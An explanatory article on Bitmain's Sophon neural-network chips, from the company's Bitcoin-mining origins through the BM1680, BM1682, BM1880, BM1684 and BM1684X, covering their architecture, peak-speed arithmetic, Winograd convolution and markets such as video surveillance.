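# Bitmain's Sophon AI chips: the BM1680, BM1682, BM1684 and BM1684X

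## From Bitcoin mining chips to AI chips: Bitmain's starting point, 2013 to 2016

Sophon is a line of computer chips that run neural networks, the mathematical models behind most of today's artificial intelligence. Bitmain, a Beijing company that had grown rich selling Bitcoin mining machines, started work on the first Sophon chip in late 2015 and put it on sale in 2017 as the BM1680. The BM1682, BM1684 and BM1684X followed, and a successor company, Sophgo, sells the line today. The name comes from Liu Cixin's science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*, where a sophon is a supercomputer the size of a proton.

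Mining chips and AI chips are both application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for one kind of task. Bitmain's managers expected their skill with mining chips to carry over to AI chips. How much of it could carry over depends on the computations each chip mainly performs.

### The company and its factory

Jihan Wu, who had studied economics and worked in private equity, met the chip designer Micree Zhan (Zhan Ketuan) in 2010. Zhan was raising money for a startup that made television set-top boxes, but Wu could not help. The next year Wu put his savings into Bitcoin, and in 2013, wanting to make mining chips, he e-mailed Zhan an explanation of the currency. Zhan told Quartz that he read about it on Wikipedia for two hours and decided at once. They founded Bitmain that year and later fought for control of it. According to the chip analyst Jon Peddie in *Bitmain’s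 AI chips are real—and radioactive* (2026), Zhan ran chip development and took 36% of the company, while Wu handled the market and took 20%.

Zhan took six months to turn the idea into a finished machine, the Antminer S1, which went on sale in November 2013. Then the price of Bitcoin collapsed, and by the end of 2014 hardly anyone wanted mining machines. Zhan thought the company might not survive a further fall. The more efficient Antminer S5 rescued the company as prices recovered in 2015, by which time several competitors had gone out of business.

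Most estimates put Bitmain's market share between 70% and 80%, although the company claimed 85% for 2017, according to BitMEX's *Unboxing Bitmain's IPO*. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan put the share at 74.5% of mining-hardware sales that year, according to Euromoney's *Bitmain listing lifts lid on crypto finances*. Caixin Global's *Top Crypto Mining-Equipment Maker Gears Up for IPO* (2018) cites figures from Bitmain's draft prospectus showing that profit rose from $48.6 million in 2015 to $701.4 million in 2017 and that about 90% of income came from mining hardware.

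Bitmain designs its chips and assembles its machines, but it has never owned a chip factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, makes the chips. By early 2018 the research firm Bernstein thought Bitmain was probably among the five biggest customers for TSMC's most advanced process, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The World’s Dominant Crypto-Mining Company Wants to Own AI*. Few newcomers to AI chips could have come to TSMC as such a large existing customer.

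### What a mining chip does

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger. Each miner takes a short string of data called the block header, which includes a number the miner can choose freely, the nonce. The miner runs the header through a scrambling function, SHA-256, then runs the result through it again. If the output is below a target value, the miner wins the block and its reward. If not, the miner changes the nonce and tries again. Nobody knows how to predict which nonce will work, so miners have to try as many as they can.

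One pass of SHA-256 takes 64 rounds of 32-bit additions, bit rotations and simple logical operations. Each round depends on the result of the previous one, so a chip cannot run the rounds of one hash in parallel. But trials with different nonces are independent, so a chip can work on many at once. Computer engineer Michael Bedford Taylor (2017) describes the usual design, in which each round has its own circuit and the circuits are connected in a pipeline. On each clock cycle, every trial moves forward one stage and one trial finishes.

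IEEE Spectrum's *Why the Biggest Bitcoin Mines Are in China* reported that Bitmain's chips use this kind of pipelining. The company's best-known machine, the Antminer S9, holds 189 chips, each with more than 100 cores that hash independently. A control board sends the block header to the chips and collects their results. By Taylor's figures, the S9 makes 13.5 trillion attempts a second, or about 71 billion per chip, and draws 1,323 watts.

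Mining moves hardly any data, because the chip makes an enormous number of attempts with one header and generates the nonces itself. Xie, Davidson, Taylor and colleagues found in *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing*, a 2018 comparison of specialised data centres, that Bitcoin chips need little or no on-chip memory and no fast links to one another. They do need power delivery and cooling. A miner's profit is the value of the coins minus the electricity bill, so designers tune the adders for low energy first and speed second.

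### What a neural-network chip does

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. Nearly all the work is therefore one operation, multiply and add, which the chip repeats over large arrays, and in that respect it resembles mining.

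Mining chips and AI chips differ in where their numbers come from. The best public account from the period is *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), which describes the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an ASIC that Google had been running in its data centres since 2015. Google tested it on six networks with 5 million to 100 million weights each. The weights of such networks generally sit in DRAM, the larger and slower memory outside the chip, so the chip has to fetch them before it can multiply by them.

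To keep its arithmetic units busy, the TPU had to perform about 1,350 multiply-adds for every byte of weights it fetched. Two of the six networks exceeded this, at 1,750 and 2,888. Both were convolutional, a type common in image recognition that applies the same small set of weights at many positions in a picture. The other four performed between 64 and 200. At 64, the chip could reach no more than about 5% of its rated speed. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that faster memory, like that on graphics cards of the time, would have tripled the TPU's actual speed.

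That explains the chip's layout. One on-chip store for intermediate results fills almost a third of the TPU's area, while the grid of multipliers fills only a quarter. A Bitcoin chip has no such store. A company moving from mining into AI could make the work easier by starting with images, where the shortage of memory bandwidth is mildest, but it would still be designing a memory system for the first time.

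### Training, inference and the arithmetic of peak speed

In training, a program adjusts a neural network's weights until the network gives good answers on example data. In inference, the trained network runs on new data, for example to label a camera picture. Training usually needs precise numbers, and engineers have mostly used floating-point formats for it. FP32, the 32-bit version, can represent very large and very small values with about seven significant digits. Inference works with much coarser numbers, often 8-bit integers (INT8), which have only 256 possible values. Quantization is the conversion from floating-point numbers to these coarser ones.

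According to figures cited by Jouppi and colleagues, an 8-bit integer multiplication takes about a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one, and an 8-bit addition takes 1/13 of the energy and 1/38 of the area. Google built its first TPU for 8-bit inference and continued to buy graphics processors (GPUs) for training. Bitmain's first AI chip would use FP32 and be designed for both training and inference.

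Chipmakers quote speed in TFLOPS, trillions of floating-point operations per second, or in TOPS, trillions of operations of any kind per second. Both are peak figures, and both come from the same multiplication:

peak speed = number of arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock rate

A multiply-add counts as two operations. The TPU has 65,536 multiply-add units and runs at 700 million cycles per second, so its peak with 8-bit numbers is 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion operations per second (92 TOPS). When both the weights and the inputs have 16 bits, the peak falls to a quarter of that, 23 TOPS. A TOPS figure therefore means little without its number format, and a figure in FP32 TFLOPS is not comparable with one in INT8 TOPS.

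The formula does not include memory. This hardly matters for a mining chip, which can run close to its peak for as long as it has power and cooling, because its units never wait for data. For an AI chip, the peak is only an upper limit, and some of Google's networks ran far below it.

### What a mining company could reuse

"Deep learning is very intensive computationally," Zhan said in Bitmain's (2017) press release announcing its first AI products, and he added that building Bitcoin hardware had prepared the company for it. Wang Jun, a veteran of Baidu and Google who led the AI work under Zhan, told Quartz that mining had moved from ordinary processors to graphics cards and then to custom silicon, that deep learning was going the same way, and that Bitmain was the best in the world at the last step.

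Much of this is fair. Packing a chip with identical arithmetic units and reducing the energy each one uses is useful for both mining and AI chips, as is a habit of working fast. Google, with far greater resources, was proud to have designed, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months. Zhan's first mining machine had taken six, although its chip was much simpler. Bitmain also had its standing with TSMC, and it knew how to build whole machines, with boards, power supplies and fans, at a low price. When Quartz asked Taylor about Bitmain's chances, he cited its system-level design, control of data-centre costs and survival in a business with thin margins, none of which is specific to neural networks.

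One weakness of Wang's analogy is that Bitcoin's hash function doesn't change, while AI methods do. A designer can build the hash function into a chip and know that next year's customers will need the same calculation. Karl Freund, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechNode (2018) that ASIC designers fix the logic early and cannot respond to new ideas in a field that moves as fast as AI. He estimated that developing such a chip costs $50 million to $100 million. Bitmain's entire profit in 2015 was at the bottom of that range.

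Custom chips also had a smaller cost advantage over GPUs in AI than in Bitcoin mining. Xie and colleagues modelled the lifetime cost of a given amount of computing on each, and found custom chips 1,057 times cheaper for Bitcoin and 199 times cheaper for convolutional networks. The convolutional network comparison used an old GPU, so the advantage over Nvidia's newer products would have been smaller still. Mistakes in an AI chip's design or software could therefore much more easily leave customers better off with a graphics card.

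Bitmain could buy some of the missing pieces. A Bitcoin chip may need nothing from outside suppliers beyond the standard building blocks of the manufacturing process. An AI chip also needs circuits that connect it to DRAM and a host computer, which designers usually license. The four blocks together cost about $1.15 million for a chip on TSMC's 28-nanometre generation, at the prices Xie and colleagues collected for late 2016, and Bitmain could easily afford that.

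Software was harder to buy. The core of a Bitcoin mining program is a loop of a few lines, and Antminer customers have no programs of their own to move onto the machine. An AI customer already has a neural network, written in a framework such as Google's TensorFlow and usually designed with a GPU in mind. The chipmaker has to supply and keep updating a compiler, a program that translates the network into the chip's instructions and schedules when each block of weights moves from memory. Jouppi and colleagues noted that the part of the TPU's driver that does this translation changes frequently, while the part that communicates with the hardware stays stable. Google's customers for the TPU were its own engineers, but Bitmain would have to support customers outside the company.

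Peddie nevertheless holds that the architecture of a mining chip "maps directly onto edge AI inference requirements". Edge AI runs neural networks near the camera or sensor instead of in a data centre. He names three shared features: massively parallel integer arithmetic, custom memory hierarchies, and high throughput on limited power. He is right about throughput and power. He is roughly right about integer arithmetic for INT8 inference, but SHA-256 uses additions and bit operations and no multiplication, so the multiplier, the central circuit of an AI chip, was new to Bitmain's designers. He is wrong about memory in Bitcoin mining chips, because engineers had spent years removing it.

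An anonymous chip-industry source took the opposite view in Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2018), saying that AI followed a different technology roadmap and that Bitmain would have "to build a new ecosystem, which is quite a big project". The source gave no details, while Peddie has the advantage of hindsight and can point to Sophon chips in products on sale. Those products show that Bitmain and its successor eventually acquired the missing skills, but not that the skills came from mining. The anonymous source better describes where the company stood in 2015.

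### Why Bitmain went ahead

Bitmain's press release dates the start of its AI chip programme to the end of 2015, as does Janet Zhao of the company's high-performance computing group in IEEE Spectrum's *Bitcoin’s Biggest Tech Player to Release AI Chips and Computers*. Peddie's date of 2017–2018 is too late, because Bitmain was already selling samples in October 2017.

Bitmain decided to move into AI in 2015, before the government policies that might seem to explain the decision. China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 dates from July 2017, and its ban on fundraising through new digital coins from that September. Wu and his colleagues explained the move in 2017 and 2018, and coverage from those years cites both the government's support for AI and its turn against cryptocurrency trading as reasons. "As a China company, we have to be prepared," Wu told Bloomberg Businessweek. But neither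 policy can have prompted the 2015 decision, and Allen Tang, a product marketer at Bitmain, told TechNode that the AI work began long before regulators grew suspicious of cryptocurrencies.

General unease about the law may still have played a part. Wu recalled that in 2013 he saw two plausible Bitcoin businesses, an exchange and mining, and chose mining because he was certain it was legal. Someone with that concern would also notice that the government could change its policy. State enthusiasm for AI probably did more to expand the programme than to start it.

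Bitmain's dependence on Bitcoin best explains the timing of its move into AI. In late 2015, a year after a crash had nearly put the founders out of business, almost everything they sold was worth buying only while Bitcoin's volatile price stayed high. Wu told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that Bitmain could not risk everything on Bitcoin, however much he wanted the currency to succeed. Zhan gave a more hopeful reason, saying that AI reminded him of the early days of Bitcoin. Other Chinese makers of mining chips came to similar conclusions, and Canaan, a smaller rival, announced its own AI chip in 2017.

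Bitmain funded its AI chips from its mining business. Zhan told Caixin Global in 2018 that most revenue still came from mining machines and that the money went mainly to support AI. Until the chips made enough money to fund their own development, another fall in the price of Bitcoin would cut the budget of the programme meant to protect the company from such falls.

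## The BM1680 and BM1682, and the turn to video surveillance, 2017 to 2018

Bitmain sent the finished design of the BM1680 to TSMC (tape-out) in April 2017 and began supplying samples in June, according to WikiChip's *Sophon BM1680*. It announced the chip on 25 October and launched it on 8 November, about two years after the company first looked at AI. The launch took place at AIWORLD, a conference in Beijing, where Zhan gave a keynote called "Planet-Scale Computing Driven by AI".

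### Inside the BM1680

TSMC made the chip on a 28-nanometre process, the same generation Google had used for its TPU. Most of the computing happens in 64 identical cores, which Bitmain calls NPUs. Each core can perform 64 FP32 operations per clock cycle and has 512 KiB of local memory, for a total of 32 MiB across the chip. A scheduling engine controls the flow of data to the cores. Up to 16 GiB of ordinary DRAM outside the chip serves as global memory and delivers at most 85.34 GB per second. The chip typically draws 25 watts and at most 41.

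WikiChip Fuse's *Bitcoin giant Bitmain enters the AI market with the BM1680 neural processor* (2017) describes the chip's local memory as visible to programs. Bitmain's compiler therefore has to select which data to keep close to the arithmetic units, a job the hardware does in an ordinary processor's cache. The chip's real speed depends heavily on how well the compiler does this.

Bitmain rated the chip at 2 TFLOPS in FP32. The clock rate follows from the peak-speed formula:

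64 cores × 64 operations = 4,096 operations per cycle

2 trillion ÷ 4,096 ≈ 490 million cycles per second (490 MHz)

This assumes that a multiply-add counts as two of the 64 operations. If Bitmain counted it as one, the implied clock rate would be about 245 MHz. Either rate is low for the process, since Google ran the TPU at 700 MHz.

Bitmain also advertised 80 billion "algorithmic operations" per second, one twenty-fifth of the TFLOPS rating. WikiChip Fuse objected that nobody knew exactly what these operations were, so the number could not be compared with any other chip's.

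The BM1680 can perform about 23 operations for every byte it fetches from memory (2 trillion operations per second divided by 85.34 billion bytes per second). An FP32 weight takes up four bytes, so the chip has to use each weight in about 47 multiply-adds to run at full speed, compared with 1,350 for the TPU. The four Google networks that were limited by memory bandwidth on the TPU used each weight at least 64 times, because Google ran their inputs in batches. On paper, all four could have run at full speed on a BM1680, provided the intermediate results fitted in local memory. Google's two convolutional networks would not have needed batches, since they used each weight about 55 and 361 times for a single input.

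This result comes mostly from the BM1680's slow arithmetic, rather than from the design of Bitmain's first memory system. The chip's global memory was 2.5 times as fast as the TPU's, but its peak speed was 1/46 as high. Even on the network that limited it to about 5% of its rated speed, the TPU performed about 4.4 trillion 8-bit operations per second, more than twice the BM1680's peak in FP32.

### An "enhanced" systolic array

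Janet Zhao of Bitmain told IEEE Spectrum that the company had adopted "enhanced systolic technology which is similar to Google TPU". A systolic array is a grid of arithmetic units that pass numbers directly to their neighbours on every clock cycle.

The TPU's grid has 256 rows and 256 columns. Each cell first receives and stores one weight. Inputs then enter from the left, one per row, and move one cell to the right on each cycle. A cell multiplies its input by its weight, adds the product to a partial sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum to the cell below. At the bottom of a column, the sum covers 256 inputs to one artificial neuron. Each row starts one cycle later than the row above it, so that inputs and partial sums reach each cell together. The calculation therefore crosses the grid as a diagonal wave.

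The grid is designed to save energy. Jouppi and colleagues explain that reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic, so the grid reads each input once and uses it in 256 columns. It also loads the next set of weights while using the current set, which hides the 256 cycles that loading takes.

Zhao did not explain what Bitmain had enhanced, and the company disclosed little about how its cores worked. Google's TPU has a single large grid of arithmetic units next to a shared memory, while Bitmain divided both the units and the memory among 64 cores. At 64 operations per cycle, a core would have the equivalent of 32 multiply-add units. If these formed a grid of four rows and eight columns, each input would serve eight columns, instead of 256 in the TPU, unless the cores also passed data to one another. Small grids leave fewer units idle on small layers, but they have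 to read memory more often. Zhao's comparison is believable as a description of the general principle, but it is little help in estimating how much energy the BM1680 saved.

### What FP32 gained and cost

FP32 made Bitmain's claim to do training plausible. Training repeatedly changes each weight by a small amount. INT8 loses changes smaller than the gap between its adjacent values, while FP32 is precise enough to keep them. Bitmain reported that it had trained the well-known image-recognition networks AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet, but its announcement did not include training times or accuracy.

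The BM1680 could train neural networks, but it was not a good choice for the job. Electronic Design, a trade magazine, called Nvidia's graphics chips the "gold standard" for training in data centres. BlockTempo, a Chinese-language cryptocurrency news site, compared Bitmain's plans in mid-2018 with Nvidia's Tesla V100, which had come out the year before. The V100 had a peak of 15 TFLOPS in FP32 and 120 TFLOPS in mixed-precision matrix multiplication. A customer would have needed about eight BM1680s to match the lower figure and 60 to match the higher one, along with software to divide the work among them.

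For inference, the fairest comparison is with chips of the same manufacturing generation, such as the TPU and one of the two processors on Nvidia's older K80 card. The figures for both come from Jouppi and colleagues, who measured the power each drew under load.

| | BM1680 | Google TPU | Nvidia K80 (one processor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 28 nm | 28 nm | 28 nm |
| Peak speed | 2 TFLOPS (FP32) | 92 TOPS (INT8) | 2.8 TFLOPS (floating point) |
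| On-chip memory | 32 MiB | 28 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Bandwidth to DRAM | 85 GB/s | 34 GB/s | 160 GB/s |
| Power | 25 W typical, 41 W maximum | 40 W under load | 98 W under load |

The BM1680 compares respectably with the K80, with 70% of the speed for less than half the power, but poorly with Google's TPU. The difference in number format matters little to a customer whose network gives equally good answers in INT8, and who could get up to 46 times as many operations per second from the TPU for about the same power. Using FP32 also meant that the BM1680's generous 32 MiB of local memory held about 8 million numbers, when it could have held more than 33 million in INT8.

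FP32's one practical advantage for inference was that customers could run a network in the format they had trained it in, without quantizing it and checking whether it had lost accuracy. This helped a newcomer with little software, but not enough to offset a factor of 46. Bitmain evidently agreed, because by mid-2018 it was promising INT8 support in its third generation.

### Cards and a server

As in its mining business, Bitmain sold finished hardware built around its chip. The SC1 was a plug-in computer card with one BM1680. It cost $589 at launch, according to DV Hardware (2017). The SC1+ had two BM1680s and a peak of 4 TFLOPS. The SC1 drew 85 watts and the SC1+ drew 150. More than half of the SC1's power went to parts other than the AI chip.

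One of those parts was an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure after manufacture. It passed data from the host computer to the BM1680s over Bitmain's own connection, the BMDNN Chiplink, which had a total bandwidth of 50 GB per second. Each BM1680 had two Chiplink ports, so Bitmain could chain several together and run them as one larger processor.

The arrangement resembles the control board and chips of an Antminer, but the AI chips needed far more data. Bitmain wanted a 3.9 GB/s connection to the host for every BM1680. WikiChip lists that requirement, along with power and heat, as a limit on how many chips could be chained together. Bitmain put at most two chips on a card.

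The SS1 server combined two SC1+ cards with an Intel Xeon processor, giving it four BM1680s and a peak of 8 TFLOPS. Bitmain sold it as a system for analysing video and images. It came with Ubuntu, Bitmain's software and ready-made models for detecting and recognising objects. Buyers could supposedly use it to detect faces straight out of the box.

Developers who wanted to run their own networks had less information. In its announcement, the company promised "full compatibility with popular AI platforms", but its list combined two frameworks, Caffe and Darknet, with networks such as VGG and ResNet, which are built in frameworks, and left out Google's TensorFlow.

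### The BM1682 and the SA3

Allen Tang of Bitmain said that mass production of the second chip, the BM1682, began in March 2018, BlockTempo reported. WikiChip's *Sophon BM1682* gives a peak of 3 TFLOPS, 50% more than the BM1680, on the same 28-nanometre process and in a package of the same size. If Bitmain kept 4,096 operations per cycle, a clock of about 730 MHz would explain the whole gain, though it may have added arithmetic units instead. WikiChip labels its data on the chip as preliminary and gives no memory figures, so there is no way to tell whether the memory kept pace with the faster arithmetic.

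When the BM1680 launched, WikiChip Fuse expected the second generation to use TSMC's newer 12-nanometre process and to ship in the second half of 2018. The BM1682 came out sooner, but Bitmain did not move to 12 nanometres until the BM1684.

In October 2018 Bitmain announced the SA3, a rack server with 18 BM1682s in three groups of six, as Electronics-Lab's *96Boards Sophon BM1880 SBC comes with AI and RISC-V core* (2018) reported. The chips had a combined peak of 54 TFLOPS, on paper more than three times the FP32 speed of a V100. Bitmain knew how to build machines with many modest chips in one box, but it would still have needed good software to spread one large neural network over 18 of them. Video from many cameras is much easier to divide, because each chip can process its own share of the cameras.

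### From internet companies to security cameras

At first Bitmain hoped to sell to the large Chinese internet companies. It told IEEE Spectrum it had talked with the technical and business teams of potential customers, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, throughout a year and a half of development. Janet Zhao said these companies worried about the price, power consumption and reliable supply of GPU-based hardware and wanted another vendor. The worry about supply was reasonable, because cryptocurrency miners had spent the previous year emptying shops of graphics cards, as Electronic Design noted. Google did not compete directly, since it offered its TPUs only through cloud services that were banned in China, according to Bloomberg Businessweek.

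But companies large enough to buy AI chips in bulk could also afford to design them. In July 2018, Baidu announced that it was developing Kunlun, a chip for running neural networks in its data centres. In September, Alibaba said it would set up a chip company called Pingtouge. MIT Technology Review's *China has never had a real chip industry* (2018) describes both projects, as well as Huawei's new Ascend chip and the startup Cambricon, then worth $2.5 billion. Two of the three customers Bitmain had named were therefore becoming competitors. This doesn't prove that either turned Bitmain down, since a company can buy chips while it develops its own.

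Security cameras were part of Bitmain's plan from the beginning. In October 2017, Electronic Design listed driverless cars and facial recognition in cameras among the chip's targets, and the SS1 already analyzed video. Bitmain emphasized security more in 2018. BlockTempo described it as the first market on which Bitmain was betting, and Zhao (2018), a reporter for TechNode, listed it ahead of cloud computing and infrastructure management among the uses Bitmain had in mind that October.

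Video surveillance was a good technical fit for Bitmain's chips. Video analysis relies heavily on convolutional networks, which suit a chip with limited memory bandwidth. Internet companies have a much wider mix of work. At Google, convolutional networks made up only 5% of the TPU's load in July 2016. Surveillance customers also tend to want the same few functions, such as finding faces or reading number plates. Bitmain could prepare those networks itself and sell a working box, which made its limited software less of a problem.

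The choice was harder to defend commercially. BlockTempo pointed out that many other Chinese AI chip companies had picked the same market, and that success there depended on sales channels as well as chips. Bitmain's existing customers were mostly mining operators. The TechNode report credited the company with "rich experience in mining and security use cases", but it had been selling AI hardware for only a year.

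### The BM1880

Bitmain's next chip, the BM1880, was small enough to work next to a camera. It launched on 17 October 2018 and combined a tensor processor with two ARM cores and a smaller controller core, so it could run Linux and a neural network without a separate host computer. The 2020 paper *Survey of Machine Learning Accelerators* lists it as a chip for video surveillance. Bitmain suggested using it to recognise faces, number plates and voices on devices with no internet connection. The company launched a 3D face-recognition terminal on the same day as the chip.

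The BM1880 computed in INT8, with a peak of 1 TOPS, or 2 TOPS with Winograd convolution, a method that needs fewer multiplications for the same result. WikiChip's *Sophon*, an overview of the family, lists its typical power as 2.5 watts. Without Winograd, that is 0.4 trillion operations per second per watt, against 0.08 trillion for the BM1680, which was of the same 28-nanometre generation. The obvious explanation for this fivefold difference is the simpler arithmetic of INT8, though a better design may account for some of it. However, the BM1880 had only 2 MB of on-chip memory, so it could not handle the same workloads as the BM1680.

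A development board with the chip cost $129, and Bitmain also offered it on a USB stick. The software now accepted networks from TensorFlow and PyTorch as well as Caffe. In *Embedded Development Boards for Edge-AI*, Imran, Mujahid and colleagues (2020) compared the board with five others by their specifications. They liked its low power consumption and its performance with TensorFlow, but said its drawback was the limited choice of development software. Peddie writes that the chip "found limited commercial deployment".

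### The 40% forecast and the prospectus

In the spring of 2018, Wu estimated that AI chips could bring in as much as 40% of Bitmain's revenue within five years. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that the company was trying to do things that graphics card makers "cannot take care of well enough". Forty percent of Bitmain's 2017 revenue of $2.5 billion is about $1 billion, equal to the price of 1.7 million SC1 cards.

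Bitmain's accounts became public on 26 September 2018, when it filed a draft prospectus for a share listing in Hong Kong. Mining hardware had provided 77% of revenue in 2016, 90% in 2017 and 94% in the first half of 2018, according to City A.M.'s *Crypto giant Bitmain reveals all in prospectus for Hong Kong IPO*. The remaining 6% for that half-year, about $170 million, included AI products and all of Bitmain's other businesses, the most important of which was its own mining, according to CoinDesk's *Bitmain By the Numbers* (2018). AI sales were probably a small fraction of the $170 million.

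AI's share of revenue could fall even while AI sales grew. Total revenue had grown about ninefold between 2016 and 2017, and almost any new business would have looked tiny beside mining hardware. For AI to reach the 40% share Wu forecast, either AI had to grow much faster than mining for five years or mining revenue had to collapse. In AI's first year on the market, mining grew faster.

By then mining was already in trouble. The prospectus showed a profit of $742 million for the first half of 2018, but leaked figures had shown a profit of $1,137 million for the first quarter. BitMEX's *Unboxing Bitmain’s IPO (Part 2)* subtracted the first-quarter figure from the half-year figure to get a second-quarter loss of $395 million. According to John's Reuters report, *Cryptocurrency giant Bitmain chooses Hong Kong for IPO*, Bitmain planned to spend the proceeds of the listing on research and development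 and on expanding production. It had hoped to raise up to $3 billion. The application expired on 26 March 2019 without a listing, according to The Star's *Crypto mining giant Bitmain lets Hong Kong IPO application lapse* (2019), so the AI programme received no money from it.

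## The BM1684 and BM1684X: how they compute and how a network is compiled for them

Bitmain had planned to launch its third large AI chip, the BM1684, in September 2018. According to WikiChip's listing of the company's 2018 roadmap, the chip was to reach 6 TFLOPS in FP32, twice the BM1682's 3 TFLOPS. A BM1686, due in June 2019, was to reach 9 TFLOPS. The BM1684 was to use TSMC's 12-nanometre process and handle both training and inference, according to WikiChip's *Sophon BM1684*.

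The chip came out a year late. Zhao reported that in October 2018 Bitmain was still promising it by the end of that year. SEMI China's *半导体产业新闻半月刊* (2019), a fortnightly digest of semiconductor news, reported its release in the issue for 9 to 22 September 2019. The digest describes it as a chip for "city brains", systems that analyse traffic and camera data from a whole city.

CNX Software's *SOPHON BM1684/BM1684X Edge AI computer delivers up to 32 TOPS* (2023) lists the BM1684's peak speed as 17.6 TOPS in INT8 but only 2.2 TFLOPS in FP32. That is about a third of the planned FP32 speed, and less than the BM1682's 3 TFLOPS. Sophgo advertises the BM1684 as six times as fast as the previous generation, apparently by comparing the new chip's INT8 speed with the old chip's FP32 speed (17.6 ÷ 3 ≈ 5.9).

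Bitmain had in effect given up on training, for which INT8 is too coarse. The BM1684 could still train a network in FP32, but more slowly than its predecessor.

Bitmain also gave the BM1684 parts that a camera system needs. Like the BM1880, the chip can work without a separate host computer, and it has eight Arm cores to run Linux. Cameras send compressed video, which has to be turned back into pictures before a neural network can use it, and the BM1684 has dedicated circuits that decode up to 32 full-HD streams at 30 pictures a second. Sophgo rates the chip for analysing 16 streams, which at 30 pictures a second each allows at most 37 billion INT8 operations per picture.

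### Inside the BM1684

As in the BM1680, the tensor processor is divided into 64 NPUs with 512 KB of local memory each. Each NPU has 16 execution units (EUs), for a total of 1,024. The peak of 2.2 TFLOPS implies a clock of about 1.07 GHz if each EU completes one FP32 multiply-add per cycle, or half that if it completes two. Either way, the chip performs eight INT8 operations in the time of one FP32 operation.

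All 64 NPUs execute the same instruction at the same time, each on its own data. This design, called SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data"), saves circuitry because the chip needs only one stream of instructions, but it works well only if the data divide evenly among the NPUs.

The data in a convolutional network are divided into channels. A colour picture starts with three (red, green and blue), and each layer turns its input channels into a new set that marks where certain patterns occur. According to Sophgo's *TPU Working Mode*, the BM1684X puts the first channel in the first NPU, the second in the second, and so on, returning to the first NPU after 64 channels. A layer with 64 channels therefore puts one in each NPU. With 66 channels, two NPUs hold two each, and the other 62 do no useful work while those two process their second channel.

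The EUs can read only local memory, which totals 32 MB. The chip also has 4 MB of shared on-chip memory for intermediate storage and, outside the chip, 12 GB of global memory, according to Sophgo's *TPU Architecture*. A calculation takes five steps:

1. The host copies the input from its own memory to global memory.
2. A copying engine, the GDMA, moves the data from global to local memory.
3. The EUs compute and write their results back to local memory.
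4. The GDMA copies the results to global memory.
5. The host collects them.

On a plug-in card, the host is the server's processor. In a standalone device, it is the BM1684's own Arm cores.

The chip can copy and compute at the same time. While the EUs work on one piece of a picture, the GDMA can fetch the next piece and store the results of the previous one. If copying and computing overlap perfectly, the job takes as long as the slower of the two.

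### One convolution in numbers

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-MLIR*, a paper on Sophgo's compiler, use a small convolution as an example. It applies 3×3 filters to a 100×100 picture with 16 channels and produces 32 channels of the same size. Each output number combines nine positions in 16 channels, so it takes 144 multiply-adds:

32 × 100 × 100 outputs × 144 = 46.08 million multiply-adds

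That is 92.16 million operations. At the BM1684's peak rates, they would take about 5.2 microseconds in INT8 and about 42 in FP32. The real time would be longer. For example, if the compiler assigned one output channel to each NPU, a layer with 32 output channels would leave half the NPUs idle and take at least 10.5 microseconds in INT8.

### Winograd convolution and the 35.2 TOPS figure

CNX Software also lists a peak of 35.2 TOPS for the BM1684 with Winograd convolution. Bitmain had already used this method to double the figure for the BM1880. In *Fast Algorithms for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), Lavin and Gray adapted the method from earlier work by Shmuel Winograd.

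Suppose a filter with three weights, g0, g1 and g2, slides along a row of four inputs, d0 to d3. It fits in two positions and so gives two outputs. Computing each output directly takes three multiplications, or six in total. Winograd's method needs four:

m1 = (d0 − d2) × g0

m2 = (d1 + d2) × (g0 + g1 + g2) ÷ 2

m3 = (d2 − d1) × (g0 − g1 + g2) ÷ 2

m4 = (d1 − d3) × g2

The outputs are m1 + m2 + m3 and m2 − m3 − m4. With inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and weights 1, 2, 3, the four products are −2, 15, 1 and −6. The outputs are then 14 and 20, the same as with the direct method. The weights don't change during inference, so software can compute their sums and halves in advance.

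In two dimensions the reduction is larger. A 2×2 block of outputs from a 3×3 filter takes 16 multiplications instead of 36, a 2.25-fold reduction. For the convolution above, the count falls from 46.08 million to 20.48 million, but the method needs about 3.2 million extra additions to prepare the inputs and combine the products. If an addition takes as much computation as a multiply-add, the overall reduction is 1.95-fold, close to the factor of two in the BM1684's specification.

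The chip performs at most 17.6 trillion operations per second. With Winograd's method, it can finish a convolution using about half as many operations, and the 35.2 trillion figure includes the multiplications saved as if the chip had done them. That figure applies only to some layers, because the method saves nothing on 1×1 filters or ordinary matrix multiplication.

INT8 makes the method harder to use, because the sum of two 8-bit numbers may not fit in 8 bits. Larger blocks save more multiplications, but Lavin and Gray warn that they reduce numerical accuracy. *Going Further With Winograd Convolutions* (2022) describes a quantization method and special circuits for 4×4 blocks. In theory these blocks need a quarter of the multiplications, but whole networks ran at most 1.83 times as fast.

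### The BM1684X

The BM1684X, which Sophgo's *Quick Start* counts as the fourth generation, can do arithmetic in 16-bit floating point.

| | BM1684 | BM1684X |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 17.6 TOPS | 32 TOPS |
| INT8 with Winograd | 35.2 TOPS | no figure quoted |
| 16-bit floating point | not supported | 16 TFLOPS |
| FP32 | 2.2 TFLOPS | 2 TFLOPS |
| Local memory | 32 MB | 16 MB |
| Full-HD streams decoded | 32 | 32 |
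| Full-HD streams analysed | 16 | 32 |

A buyer who compared only the largest INT8 numbers would think the newer chip slower. Without Winograd, it is 1.8 times as fast.

The 16-bit formats are useful for networks that lose accuracy in INT8. INT8's 256 levels must cover the full range of a layer's values. If a few outliers widen that range to between −100 and 100, the levels are about 0.78 apart, and everything between −0.39 and 0.39 becomes zero. Floating-point numbers avoid this because their steps are finer near zero. Of the BM1684X's two 16-bit floating-point formats, FP16 is more precise and BF16 has the same range as FP32.

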